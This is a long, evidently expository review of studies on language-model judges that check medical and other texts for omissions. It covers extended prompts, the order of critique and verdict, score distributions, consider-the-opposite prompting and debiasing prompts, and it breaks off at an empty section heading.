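OmissionBench judges have the transcript, which contains the missing fact. A judge of a chatbot's medical advice usually has only the patient's question and the answer, so it has to know what a good answer would contain. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on this task with two datasets.

MedExpert has 108 questions that clinicians wrote about prenatal care and the mental health of young adults. Five models answered each question, giving 540 answers. Clinicians listed the omissions in each answer and graded how much harm each omission could do. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if any omission was worse than mild, and 34% of the answers were incomplete.

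HealthBench is a much larger set of synthetic health conversations, with criteria written by clinicians for what a good answer should include. DeLucia and colleagues kept 1,281 conversations in which a layperson asks a single question in English. They had GPT-4.1 check a prepared "ideal" answer to each question against the criteria, and counted the answer as incomplete if it met fewer than 75% of them. By that standard, 77% were incomplete. Because a model produced these labels, the HealthBench results partly measure agreement between models, a problem the MedExpert labels don't have.

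The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a Llama model with extra biomedical training) and GPT-5 Mini. None is among the strongest models today. The judges graded either on a three-point scale, which covers only whether the answer leaves out anything it shouldn't and how much that matters, or on a five-point scale that describes the possible harm at each level. DeLucia and colleagues also tested checklists that the judge generates for each question.

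For each scale there was a plain prompt and an extended one. The extended prompt made three additions:

1. an instruction to "actively search for missing clinical information", including warning signs and alternative diagnoses;
2. a four-step analysis, in which the judge identifies the medical issue, lists what a doctor would consider, states what the answer left out, and weighs how much that matters;
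3. worked examples from the same dataset, three for the three-point scale and ten for the five-point scale.

In one example, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant asks about itching on her hands and feet. The chatbot reassures her and suggests moisturiser and loose clothing. The answer gets the lowest score because it doesn't mention cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver condition that can cause stillbirth.

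The extended prompts raised recall, the same quantity as the detection rate, in all 12 combinations of model, scale and dataset, and raised F1 in 11 of them. With Llama on the three-point scale, F1 on HealthBench went from 0.07 to 0.61. However, F1 is misleading when most of the texts are incomplete. A judge that called every HealthBench answer incomplete would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.77, giving it an F1 of 0.87, which is higher than the best F1 any of these judges reached on HealthBench (0.83).

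DeLucia and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates for these prompts, but the rates follow from the published figures. If *s* is the share of incomplete answers, then

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × *s* / (1 − *s*).

With *s* = 0.77, this gives the approximate rates in the table. Each cell shows the plain prompt first, then the extended one.

| Judge on HealthBench | Scale | Detection | False alarms | AUC |
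|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | Three-point | 4% → 47% | 1% → 28% | 0.53 → 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Five-point | 27% → 68% | 9% → 47% | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Three-point | 1% → 26% | 1% → 19% | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Five-point | 11% → 54% | 7% → 40% | 0.53 → 0.59 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Three-point | 39% → 57% | 16% → 42% | 0.64 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Five-point | 68% → 84% | 37% → 66% | 0.66 → 0.62 |

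DeLucia and colleagues describe AUC as flat in all cases and conclude that the extended prompts only shifted the threshold. That is about right on average, since AUC rose in seven of the 12 combinations and fell in five, with a mean change of less than 0.02. But some individual changes are too large to call flat. With 1,281 answers, the sampling error on one of these AUCs is roughly 0.02, so Llama's rise from 0.53 to 0.63 is very unlikely to be chance, and GPT-5 Mini's fall from 0.64 to 0.58 is probably not chance either.

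The extended prompt may have improved Llama's result more by spreading out its scores than by helping it notice omissions. With the plain three-point prompt, Llama almost never gave the lowest score, so most answers were tied, and ties pull AUC towards 0.5. With the plain five-point scale, it already reached an AUC of 0.65, and the extended prompt didn't improve on that. GPT-5 Mini already used the three-point scale properly, and the additions hurt its results more than they helped. If this reading is correct, an instruction to search for gaps helps most when a judge passes nearly everything, and a finer scale could have the same effect.

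On MedExpert, where clinicians supplied the labels directly, every judge was close to chance, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.56 whichever prompt it was given. DeLucia and colleagues calculated that a clinic using a judge to decide which answers a clinician should check would have to send 90% to 92% of all answers for review to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

### Why the judge finds too many gaps

Any answer to a medical question leaves out nearly everything known about the subject, so a judge that looks for gaps will always find some. The hard part is deciding which ones matter. DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to sort the judges' errors into types. In 50% to 81% of false alarms, depending on the grading method, the answer had dealt safely with the patient's question, but the judge flagged something missing that a clinician would consider optional. In others, the judge flagged missing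 specialist-level detail, such as exact risk percentages. These made up 15.4% of false alarms with the plain three-point prompt and 34.4% with the extended one.

The extended prompts made the judges notice more gaps. Among the incomplete answers that a judge passed, the share where it showed no awareness of the clinician's concern fell from 77.0% to 49.9% on the three-point scale, and from 64.3% to 54.3% on the five-point scale. But the share where it noticed the gap and dismissed it as minor rose by 27.3 and 12.8 percentage points, respectively. So the judges both complained about trivial gaps and excused serious ones. One of the judge models sorted these cases, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even when a judge and a clinician both call an answer incomplete, they often have different gaps in mind.

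Chen and colleagues studied the same difficulty on a task that doesn't depend on clinical opinion. They asked models to list every word that can have a given meaning, and compared the lists with the synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database. The largest Qwen2.5 model named 58% of the listed synonyms on average, up from 23% for the smallest. But only 13% of the words it supplied were in WordNet. WordNet is incomplete, so some of the other words were probably real synonyms, and 13% is a lower bound on the share that were correct.

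They explain the low precision partly with base rates. Suppose that a share *b* of the candidates a model considers are correct, that it accepts a correct one with probability *t*, and that it accepts a wrong one with probability *f*. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is then

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a model accepts 90% of correct candidates (*t* = 0.9) and 5% of incorrect ones (*f* = 0.05), which makes it a good judge of single items. If half the candidates are correct, as in a typical test of judging, 95% of those it accepts are correct. If it has to come up with the candidates itself and only one in a hundred is correct, that falls to 15%. A judge told to find what is missing from a text is in the second situation, because few of the many things the text doesn't say belong in it.

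Models also noticed extra words more reliably than missing ones when they reviewed finished answer keys. On the synonym task, their rate of falsely reporting omissions in correct keys was 27 percentage points higher than their rate of detecting real ones. For extra words, detection exceeded false alarms by 20 points. Gaps in WordNet, the reference for this task, may explain some of the false alarms, but models also struggled to spot missing words in the task with a mechanical rule, where the reference is certainly complete. Repeated review can therefore keep shortening a key without making it more complete. In a production system with 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered extra entries ten to one among the errors in model-written keys, though a model judge counted the errors.

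Models writing tests for computer programs made a related mistake by inventing requirements. Test suites written by the Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs they were run on. In one batch of 164 suites, 70% ran without trouble but rejected the reference solution because they expected the wrong output. After Chen and colleagues corrected the expected outputs, every suite that still failed required the program to raise an error on inputs that the specification never mentions. This is similar to the judge marking down a patient leaflet for lacking exact risk percentages.

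To fix this, they ran each suite on one program known to be correct and discarded the suite if it rejected that program. This cut the share of correct programs that the suites rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the suites survived. Someone tuning a judge could do the same by running the new prompt on a few texts that experts have accepted as complete. They could then revise the prompt to rule out any complaint the judge makes about those texts, for instance by saying that exact risk percentages aren't required, before trusting the judge on unchecked texts.

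## Writing a critique before the verdict

DeLucia and colleagues tested extended prompts that asked the judge for a four-step analysis as well as a score. These prompts also added worked examples, so we can't tell from the results what effect the analysis had by itself. Many developers ask for written reasons anyway, expecting that writing them will improve the judge's verdict, but this only makes sense if the judge writes the reasons before the verdict.

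### Three output orders

A developer can ask a judge for a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or a verdict alone, and switching between these takes a small change to the prompt. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges return a record with two fields, an explanation and a true-or-false verdict. They reversed the order by swapping the fields, and got a verdict alone by telling the judge to leave the explanation empty.

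The order can matter because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. If a judge grading the clinical note that omits the penicillin allergy first writes that the allergy is missing, its verdict depends partly on those words. If it writes PASS first, it may still mention the allergy afterward, but the PASS stands unless a person or program reads the critique and overrules it.

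In symbols, let *x* be the prompt and the text, *c* the critique and *v* the verdict. A verdict-first judge draws *v* from p(*v* | *x*). A critique-first judge draws *c* from p(*c* | *x*) and then *v* from p(*v* | *x*, *c*), so its overall chance of giving verdict *v* is

Σ p(*c* | *x*) × p(*v* | *x*, *c*), summed over all the critiques it might write.

This sum need not equal the verdict-first judge's p(*v* | *x*). A good critique can identify an omission that an immediate verdict would miss, but a mistaken critique can lead the judge toward the wrong verdict.

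Asking for a critique may affect the verdict even when the verdict comes first, because the model reads the request before writing either one. A judge that reasons privately before it answers (covered in a later section) works through its reasons first, whichever order the prompt asks for.

### The early advice

*G-Eval* (2023), an influential method, gives the judge evaluation steps that a model has written from the grading criteria, then asks for a score. Chiang and Lee re-examined it the same year and found that the steps didn't always bring scores closer to human ratings, but that asking the judge to explain its rating did. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) presented it as settled that explanations make a judge's results more accurate and closer to those of people.

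*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) compared prompts that ask for the analysis before the rating with prompts that ask for the rating first. The analysis-first prompts did better on 85% of the evaluation metrics, and the rating-first judge sometimes gave reasons that didn't fit the score it had just written.

The other, *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), is less encouraging. It used 25 sets of model-written dialogues, all chosen because they had problems such as repetition or contradictions. In one configuration, an early GPT-4 model gave a mean score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. The paper's explanation is that the reasons influence the score that follows them. But here the judge scored flawed dialogues more generously when it wrote its reasons first, which is the opposite of what someone looking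 for omissions wants.

G-Eval detected omissions poorly. When Fox and colleagues ran a version of it on OmissionBench, its paired discrimination was 0.568 on omissions and 0.890 on commissions. It flagged 26.8% of the incomplete notes and 12.5% of the complete ones.

### A direct comparison of the three orders

The most thorough comparison is by Zhang and colleagues, from September 2026. They used two judges, the very small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. In each call, the judge saw a question, an answer and one rubric criterion, and decided whether the answer met the criterion. Two small models wrote the answers, in both medicine and science, so with two judges there were eight settings.

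The correct verdicts, or gold labels, came from a majority vote of three stronger models: GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Measured against these labels, the verdict-first order was the most accurate of the three orders in five of the eight settings.

Verdict-first had a higher true-positive rate than critique-first and a lower true-negative rate. A positive here is a point in the answer's favour. Suppose the criterion is that the answer tells an unconscious patient's family to go to hospital. An answer that leaves this out fails the criterion, and the true-negative rate is the share of such failures that the judge catches. The true-negative rate is therefore the detection rate, and the true-positive rate is one minus the false-alarm rate. So the verdict-first judge caught fewer failures and raised fewer false alarms than the critique-first judge. A threshold shift would move both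 rates in these directions, and the slight edge in accuracy doesn't settle whether one order also made the judge better at telling passes from failures.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-120B check whether each critique supported its verdict. Critiques written after the verdict did so more often than critiques written before it in seven of the eight settings. They count this in favour of verdict-first, but it is weak evidence of good judging. A judge that has already committed itself only has to write a justification, and it can write a consistent one for a wrong verdict. A mismatch in the other order is more worrying, because there the judge wrote out its reasons and then gave a verdict that they didn't support. (The checking model also counted vague critiques as mismatches, so not all of these were contradictions.)

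The verdict-only judge gave the most consistent verdicts over five repeated calls, as one would expect if each new critique adds some randomness. A second test of stability added a sentence telling the judge to be strict or lenient about indirect evidence. The verdict-first judge changed its verdicts least in seven of the eight settings.

### What happened when the verdicts trained other models

Zhang and colleagues then used the judges' verdicts as rewards to train the two small answering models, and had GPT-OSS-120B score the trained models on four test sets. Verdict-first gave the best mean score in 12 of 16 comparisons. The gains depend heavily on the judge. The table shows this by averaging the published scores (from 0 to 1) over each judge's eight comparisons.

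| Judge used in training | Verdict-first against critique-first | Verdict only against critique-first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +0.018 (better in 8 of 8) | +0.008 (better in 4, worse in 3, tied in 1) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | below +0.001 (better in 4, worse in 2, tied in 2) | −0.002 (better in 4, worse in 4) |

They suggest that a weak judge may anchor on its own inaccurate critique, and that giving the verdict first prevents this. The results fit this explanation, since the order made no difference on average with the stronger of the two judges.

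Anchoring can't explain the whole gain, though. With the small judge, verdict-first also beat verdict-only by 0.010 on average, and in neither case did the judge write a critique before its verdict. That part, about half of the total gain, must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Results were also less favourable to verdict-first in a follow-up with a 7-billion-parameter judge and answering model, where it beat critique-first by 0.001 to 0.009 on three of the four test sets but lost by 0.035 on the fourth.

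The experiment also doesn't closely match the task of finding omissions, because the rubric names each point in advance and the judge doesn't have to think of it. Writing a critique might help more when the judge has to find the missing points itself, since it could use the critique to search for them, but Zhang and colleagues tested judges on rubric criteria, not planted omissions. Their labels also come from models, and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of one of the judges, was a labeller, the consistency checker and the final grader.

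### How reasoning first narrows the scores

When a judge scores a text, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and the usual practice is to keep only the likeliest. Suppose a judge gives a complete note a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and gives the incomplete version 80% and 20%. The likeliest score is 8 for both, so they tie, but the mean scores are 8.4 and 8.2, which correctly ranks the complete note higher.

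Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether a brief explanation before the score, a form of chain of thought, preserves this information. They used GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on two datasets in which people had picked the better of two chatbot responses. Explaining first made the distribution narrower in every case. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time on the first dataset, the standard deviation was 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

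They attribute the narrowing to commitment. Once the judge has written one line of reasoning, the score reflects that line and no longer the others it might have taken. The law of total variance makes the same point:

Var(score) = E[Var(score | *c*)] + Var(E[score | *c*]).

The first term is the spread that remains after a given critique, averaged over critiques. The second is the variation between critiques, which a single critique can't reveal.

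The narrowing often reduced accuracy. With the mean score, judges that gave no explanation did better in 30 of 40 comparisons where they scored responses. When judges scored single responses from the first collection, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean score, but only 1.4 with the most likely score. Most of the gain came from the small models, while GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

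The results reversed when the judge had to say which of two responses was better without scoring them. On the second collection, Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% with an explanation to 33.4% without one, which is worse than guessing. Small models apparently need to work through a comparison before they can name a winner. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistent judges were and also found that the effect of explanations depended on the model. Removing the explanation made most judges less consistent on clear-cut comparisons. On hard ones, it made weaker models such as Qwen3-30B much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, were as consistent as before or slightly more so.

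None of these comparisons deliberately removed content from the texts, but they suggest that a developer whose judge keeps giving complete and incomplete texts the same score should try dropping the explanation and computing the mean score from the model's probabilities. If the provider doesn't expose those probabilities, averaging several separate answers, as Fox and colleagues did, recovers some of the same information.

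### When the critique names the gap and the score stays

Even when a judge writes its critique first, it may base its score on something the critique leaves out. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which proposes a way to test judges for after-the-fact rationalisation, cites research in which models relied on a cue in the prompt but did not mention it in their written reasoning. Judges also sometimes write down a serious fault and then score the text as if it hardly mattered.

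*RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model judges with expert graders on mathematics solutions by real students. In two of its worked cases, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too many marks. The experts enforced the steps that the rubric required, but the judge was lenient when the solution looked plausible or reached the right answer. *RealMath-Eval* attributes the failure more to how the judge turned errors into marks than to missed errors. A judge that misses an omission would need help finding it, while a judge that notices the omission but still marks too generously would need a rule for how many marks to deduct.

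A judge that notices an omission but deducts little for it isn't always clearly wrong. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a candidate in a Thai bar exam reached the right answers and gave the substance of the law but never cited the section number, 1023/1. Three model judges, from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, each named the missing section in their reasons and took off about one tier of the marking scheme. The three human examiners gave the answer 1, 7 and 8. The exam's rules didn't settle whether an unnamed section should count as missing, so the judges' small deduction was as defensible as the examiners' marks.

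When the judges in DeLucia and colleagues' study rated a gap as minor, they were wrong according to the clinicians' severity grades.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A judge can also correctly call a text incomplete while citing a gap that doesn't matter and missing the one that does. To see how often this happened, DeLucia and colleagues took the 8,725 cases in which a judge agreed with the clinician labels that an answer was incomplete. They had GPT-5 Mini compare the two sets of reasons, after giving it examples that two of the researchers had sorted by hand. The reasons matched fully in 24.6% of cases, partly in 45.2%, and not at all in 30.2%.

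In one of these cases, a pregnant woman asks about lifting weights. The clinician and the judge both marked the answer as incomplete, but for different reasons. The clinician's concern was that it didn't warn her against weights that could drop on her abdomen. The judge's critique was that it left out when to stop exercising and conditions such as preeclampsia, which involves dangerously high blood pressure.

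The 24.6% is generous in one respect, because a judge got full credit if it raised the clinician's concern among any number of others, so a judge that listed everything it could think of would score well. GPT-5 Mini, which sorted the reasons, was also one of the judges, and it may have sorted its own reasons more leniently or more strictly than the others'.

The same counts give a rough detection rate that takes the judges' reasons into account. Across all the judges and grading scales, the judge passed an answer that was incomplete by the clinicians' standard in another 8,759 cases. The judges therefore failed 50% of the incomplete answers, 35% for a reason that at least partly matched the clinician's and 12% for one that matched fully. They also failed 36% of the complete answers. When judge and clinician agreed that an answer was complete, their reasons matched fully in 49.4% of cases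 and not at all in 49.3%.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar drop on a different task, in which judges had to notice when an answer relied on a clause that a newer version of a document had replaced. The judges had both versions. When any complaint counted as a catch, one Qwen2.5 model caught 62% of the faulty answers and a Gemma model caught 76%. When the judge had to say that the clause was no longer in force, the figures were 33% and 24%. Nearly all of the complaints about faulty answers named the right clause, but many gave the wrong reason. The judges also objected to a large share of the correct answers.

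Scoring reasons is difficult. In a check of 50 replies, that study's automatic scorer agreed with a person on only 35, and 10 of the 15 disagreements were about whether the judge had the wrong clause or the wrong reason. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the drop is large.

A judge's wrong reasons do the most damage when someone acts on them. DeLucia and colleagues point out that a system that rewrote answers to fix the judge's complaints would add optional material and leave the dangerous omission in place. Feedback from a judge can work well when the judge is told what to look for. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the rubric and had it choose improvements, and one round of revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points out of 100. In DeLucia and colleagues' main comparisons, the judges had no list of what the answer should contain.

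### Taking the verdict from the written list

If a judge's reasons are sometimes better than its score, a developer can ignore the score and base the verdict on the reasons. Fox and colleagues' hand-written omission judge did slightly better when the verdict came from its list of critical omissions instead of its score. The list and the score came from the same calls, which makes the comparison clean.

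The gain in detection is as uncertain as the drop in false alarms, though. Over two runs, the list caught about 56 incomplete notes and the score about 49, out of 586 judgements. Among the GPT-family judges, this was also the only overall score that could flag incomplete notes significantly more often than complete ones while keeping false alarms below 5%. But the list shows the clinician which fact to check, and it costs nothing extra.

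A developer can go further and let a program decide which complaints count. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested this on reviewing agents, not on judges of text. One model proposed an option, a second reviewed it, and Ali applied two rules to the same review. Under the first, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under the second, it took effect only if the reviewer's written record correctly showed that the proposal broke a fixed requirement and that the recommended replacement met it.

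In one set of tasks, two open models acting as reviewers each replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones under the first rule. Under the second, both kept all 96, as the rule guarantees, and made as many exact repairs to proposals that broke the requirement as under the first. However, the second rule also prevented them from improving proposals that were acceptable but not the best. On a second set of tasks, this lowered the rate of successful improvements by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other.

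Asking the reviewer to write more didn't have a reliable effect. When Ali required an extra figure in the record, one model's correct choices fell from 23 to 17 out of 288, and the other's rose from 24 to 34.

The equivalent for a judge of clinical notes would be to require a quotation from the transcript with every omission it reports, and to discard any report whose quotation isn't in the transcript. A simple program could check the quotations, which would remove omissions the judge had invented. The program couldn't determine whether the note records the same fact in other words, or whether the fact was worth recording.

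## Asking the judge to consider the opposite

A judge that writes a critique still chooses what to write about, and if a text looks fine at first, it may only collect reasons to pass it. The instruction to consider the opposite requires the judge to look for reasons why its first impression might be wrong. Psychologists developed the technique for people decades before anyone tried it on language models.

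### Where the technique comes from

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases in social judgement come from a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about a social issue and one on how people test their first impression of someone's personality. In each, they got some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more salient, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

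In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. Lord and colleagues describe the fairness instruction as more "demand-laden", meaning that it gave participants a stronger hint about how to behave, so a wish to please the experimenters probably doesn't explain the result. A likelier explanation is that people who already think they are being fair don't know what to do differently when told to be fair, whereas considering the opposite gives them a specific thing to do.

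Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, review later work and call the technique widely successful. In one experiment they describe, people rated a scientific study less partially after considering whether they would have thought as well of it if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Axt and To give three possible explanations for such effects:

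- people average the two possibilities and end up somewhere in between;
- thinking of alternatives makes people less certain, so they move towards the middle of the scale;
- people judge an outcome as likelier when they can easily imagine it, and the exercise makes them imagine an outcome they had ignored.

Why the exercise works matters for a model judge. If it works through averaging or uncertainty, it would pull every score towards the middle, which would not help the judge tell a complete note from an incomplete one. Only the third explanation involves thinking of something new. Axt and To also describe a follow-up experiment in which the exercise reduced bias only when people found the alternative believable.

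The effect can also vary between criteria. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people scored a supplier after seeing a high anchor, a starting value that tends to pull later judgements towards it. Considering the opposite lowered their average score for cost from 6.21 to 5.75, but their scores for service didn't differ measurably (5.30 without it and 5.09 with it).

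The people in these experiments mostly had a belief or first impression that distorted how they read the evidence. A model judge usually has no opinion about the patient in a clinical note, but it overlooks what the note leaves out. The psychology experiments don't show whether considering the opposite fixes that.

### "Could you be wrong?"

The shortest way to ask a language model to consider the opposite is a follow-up question. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o a question and, after it answered, asked "Could you be wrong?" The model was answering questions, not judging someone else's text.

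In the first of Hills's three examples, the model had to assign each word in a list to Sara or John, and it gave Sara the family words and John the office words. When asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes. The second example was a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that other researchers had made up to see whether models would admit ignorance. The model first picked an answer confidently, but after the follow-up it pointed out that the disorder appeared to be fictional.

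In the third example, Hills asked about the "too much choice" effect, the popular idea that people with more options are less likely to choose, or less happy with their choice. The first answer explained the effect, gave evidence for it and offered advice, but left out a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that had found an average effect of "virtually zero". The model raised the controversy as soon as Hills asked the follow-up question.

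Hills ran each case more than ten times, with consistent results, and reports that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 responded similarly. But Hills gives no scores, and the first answer was flawed in all three examples. A model can truthfully say "Yes, I could be wrong" about any answer. Without sound first answers for comparison, the examples can't show whether the model's doubts help identify which answers to distrust.

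Hills also suggests repeating the question until the model runs out of criticisms. This makes sense for someone exploring a topic but looks risky for a judge, since the judges that DeLucia and colleagues studied already flagged many gaps that clinicians considered optional.

### Asking which answer is worse

A judge comparing two answers can name the worse one instead of the better one. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, call this goal-reversed prompting. They took an existing judging prompt, in which the judge writes its own answer, compares both candidates with it, corrects their mistakes and identifies important missing information. They changed the final question to "which assistant's answer is worse" and adjusted the labels to match.

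They tested the judge on JudgeBench, with 350 pairs of answers covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and got credit only if it was right both times. The table gives the percentage of pairs it got right.

| Judge | Which is better? | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0 | 66.0 |

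The gains are modest. Gemini's is eight pairs, and Song and colleagues give no significance tests. Claude's is the largest, but its "which is better" score comes from re-scoring an earlier study's published results, so something besides the question may explain part of the difference. In a cleaner comparison, which used a short prompt without the step-by-step procedure, the reversed question raised GPT-4o's score from 47.1 to 51.4 and Claude's from 48.6 to 53.1. On another 270 pairs, with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o gained two pairs and Claude five.

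Asking which answer is worse is logically the same as asking which is better, so a judge with a settled view would give the same verdict either way. The reversed wording may direct the judge's attention to faults instead of merits. Or it may only make the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers, which would raise its score under the strict scoring rule even if it noticed no more faults. Under that rule, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0, and one that picks at random each time scores 25 on average.

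Even if the gain is real, it may not carry over to detecting omissions. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise the better answer to a hard question, not whether it notices a deleted fact. The long prompt already told the judge to look for missing information before Song and colleagues reversed the question, so that instruction can't explain the difference. Asking which answer is worse also requires two answers, and a judge that receives a single clinical note has only one.

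### Arguing against the first verdict

With a single text, the judge can argue against itself. Hills mentions a related exercise for people, the pre-mortem, in which they suppose that a decision turned out badly and explain why. For a judge that has just passed a note, it might read:

> You judged this note PASS. Suppose that verdict is wrong. Make the strongest case for FAIL, using the transcript. Then give your final verdict, PASS or FAIL.

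After a FAIL, the developer would swap the two words. Because the final verdict comes last, the argument can still change it.

The danger is that a model can write a decent case against almost anything. Suppose the judge reverses a share *r* of its verdicts, whichever verdict it gave first and whether or not the note is complete. If it originally flagged a share *x* of some group of notes, it now flags

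(1 − *r*)*x* + *r*(1 − *x*) = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*x*.

If a judge reverses a fraction *r* of its verdicts at random, the gap between its detection rate *d* and its false-alarm rate *f* shrinks from *d* − *f* to (1 − 2*r*)(*d* − *f*). For example, Fox and colleagues' yes-or-no judge that checked only accuracy flagged 9.6% of incomplete notes and 8.9% of complete ones. If it reversed 30% of its verdicts at random, it would flag 33.8% of the incomplete notes and 33.6% of the complete ones. Detection would more than triple, but the judge would be slightly worse at telling the two kinds apart.

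The exercise works only if the judge changes a PASS to a FAIL more often when the note is incomplete than when it is complete. That depends on whether its argument for FAIL is more convincing when something really is missing.

### General debiasing prompts

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of setting up a judge, including a plain baseline, on five models. None of the nine setups asks the judge to argue against its verdict, but the comparison gives an idea of how much general debiasing can achieve. The judges chose between two answers or called a tie. Soumik counted how often they agreed with human preferences in 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers. The study also used 200 comparisons from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is only superficially appealing.

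In the most successful strategy on MT-Bench, the judge scored both answers against a five-part rubric and reasoned step by step, then repeated this with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
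| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

Claude gained 11.5 points on MT-Bench and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.5, and both gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Llama's 4.5-point gain did not, and the other two models' scores barely changed. On LLMBar, the same strategy made three of the five judges worse. Soumik attributes the harm from swapping the order to correct verdicts turning into ties, which are never the right answer on LLMBar.

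Some of the extra agreement on MT-Bench may also come from judges calling more ties. People called 24% of those pairs ties, while Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash each called only 4% with the plain prompt. The combined strategy raised that to 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemini. More ties can't fully explain the gains, though, because GPT-4o's ties rose just as steeply and its agreement barely improved. Claude's ties fell from 24% to 12%.

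Completeness was one of the rubric's five parts. Used alone, the rubric changed agreement on MT-Bench by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of the changes was significant.

Soumik also ran a small test with real omissions. It used 25 pairs, each made of a full answer averaging 485 words and a copy cut to about 40% of that length. The five judges together preferred the full answer in 121 of 125 cases with the plain prompt and in 120 with the combined strategy. The plain prompt left almost no room for improvement, but the test is also very easy, because the judge sees both versions side by side and could pass by simply preferring the longer one.

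On 50 other pairs, where one version was meant to be a padded copy of the other with no new facts, Llama and both Gemini models tended to prefer the longer version. With the combined strategy, four of the five judges shifted further towards the longer version, including Claude and GPT-4o, which had slightly preferred the shorter one and now preferred the longer. A preference for length would hardly help a judge notice that a note is missing one line.

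### Is the improvement superficial?

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, argue that debiasing prompts often only appear to work. They studied social stereotypes, mostly with older models that were answering questions, not judging. Each question comes with a short passage that contains the answer in one version but not in the other, where the right response is "unknown".

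Of the three methods they tested, reprompting is the closest to "could you be wrong?" because the model reflects on its answer and then answers again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Model | Passage lacks the answer | Passage contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 44.9 → 34.5 | 44.0 → 55.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.9 → 42.0 | 77.3 → 67.7 |
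| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.6 → 87.4 | 89.1 → 64.7 |

Mistral and GPT-3.5 became more likely to say "unknown", so they improved on questions the passage didn't answer and got worse on questions it did. Llama2 became less likely to say it, with the opposite effect. Averaged over the two kinds of question, Llama2's performance stayed level and the other models got worse. This is much like a shift in a judge's threshold.

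Another method, adding a phrase to the prompt, had a more extreme effect on Mistral. It raised correct answers from 35.9% to 90.0% when the passage lacked the answer, but cut them from 77.3% to 17.1% when the passage contained it. The usual bias score still improved in both cases because it excludes "unknown" responses.

Yang and colleagues also gave the models a task closer to judging, which was to decide whether a given answer was biased. Llama2-7B-Chat wrongly found bias in over 90% of the unbiased cases. These models are far behind current ones, so the results may not hold for a newer judge, although three somewhat later models that Yang and colleagues tested showed the same drift towards evasive answers.

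An alternative is to leave the judge's prompt alone and check its verdicts separately, which avoids relying on the judge to catch its own mistakes. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), cited by Soumik, proposes a reasoning-based detector that screens a judge's verdicts for signs of bias. But a detector that looks for known biases, such as a preference for long answers, would miss an allergy left out of a note unless it also compared the note with the transcript.

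### Which omissions it could expose

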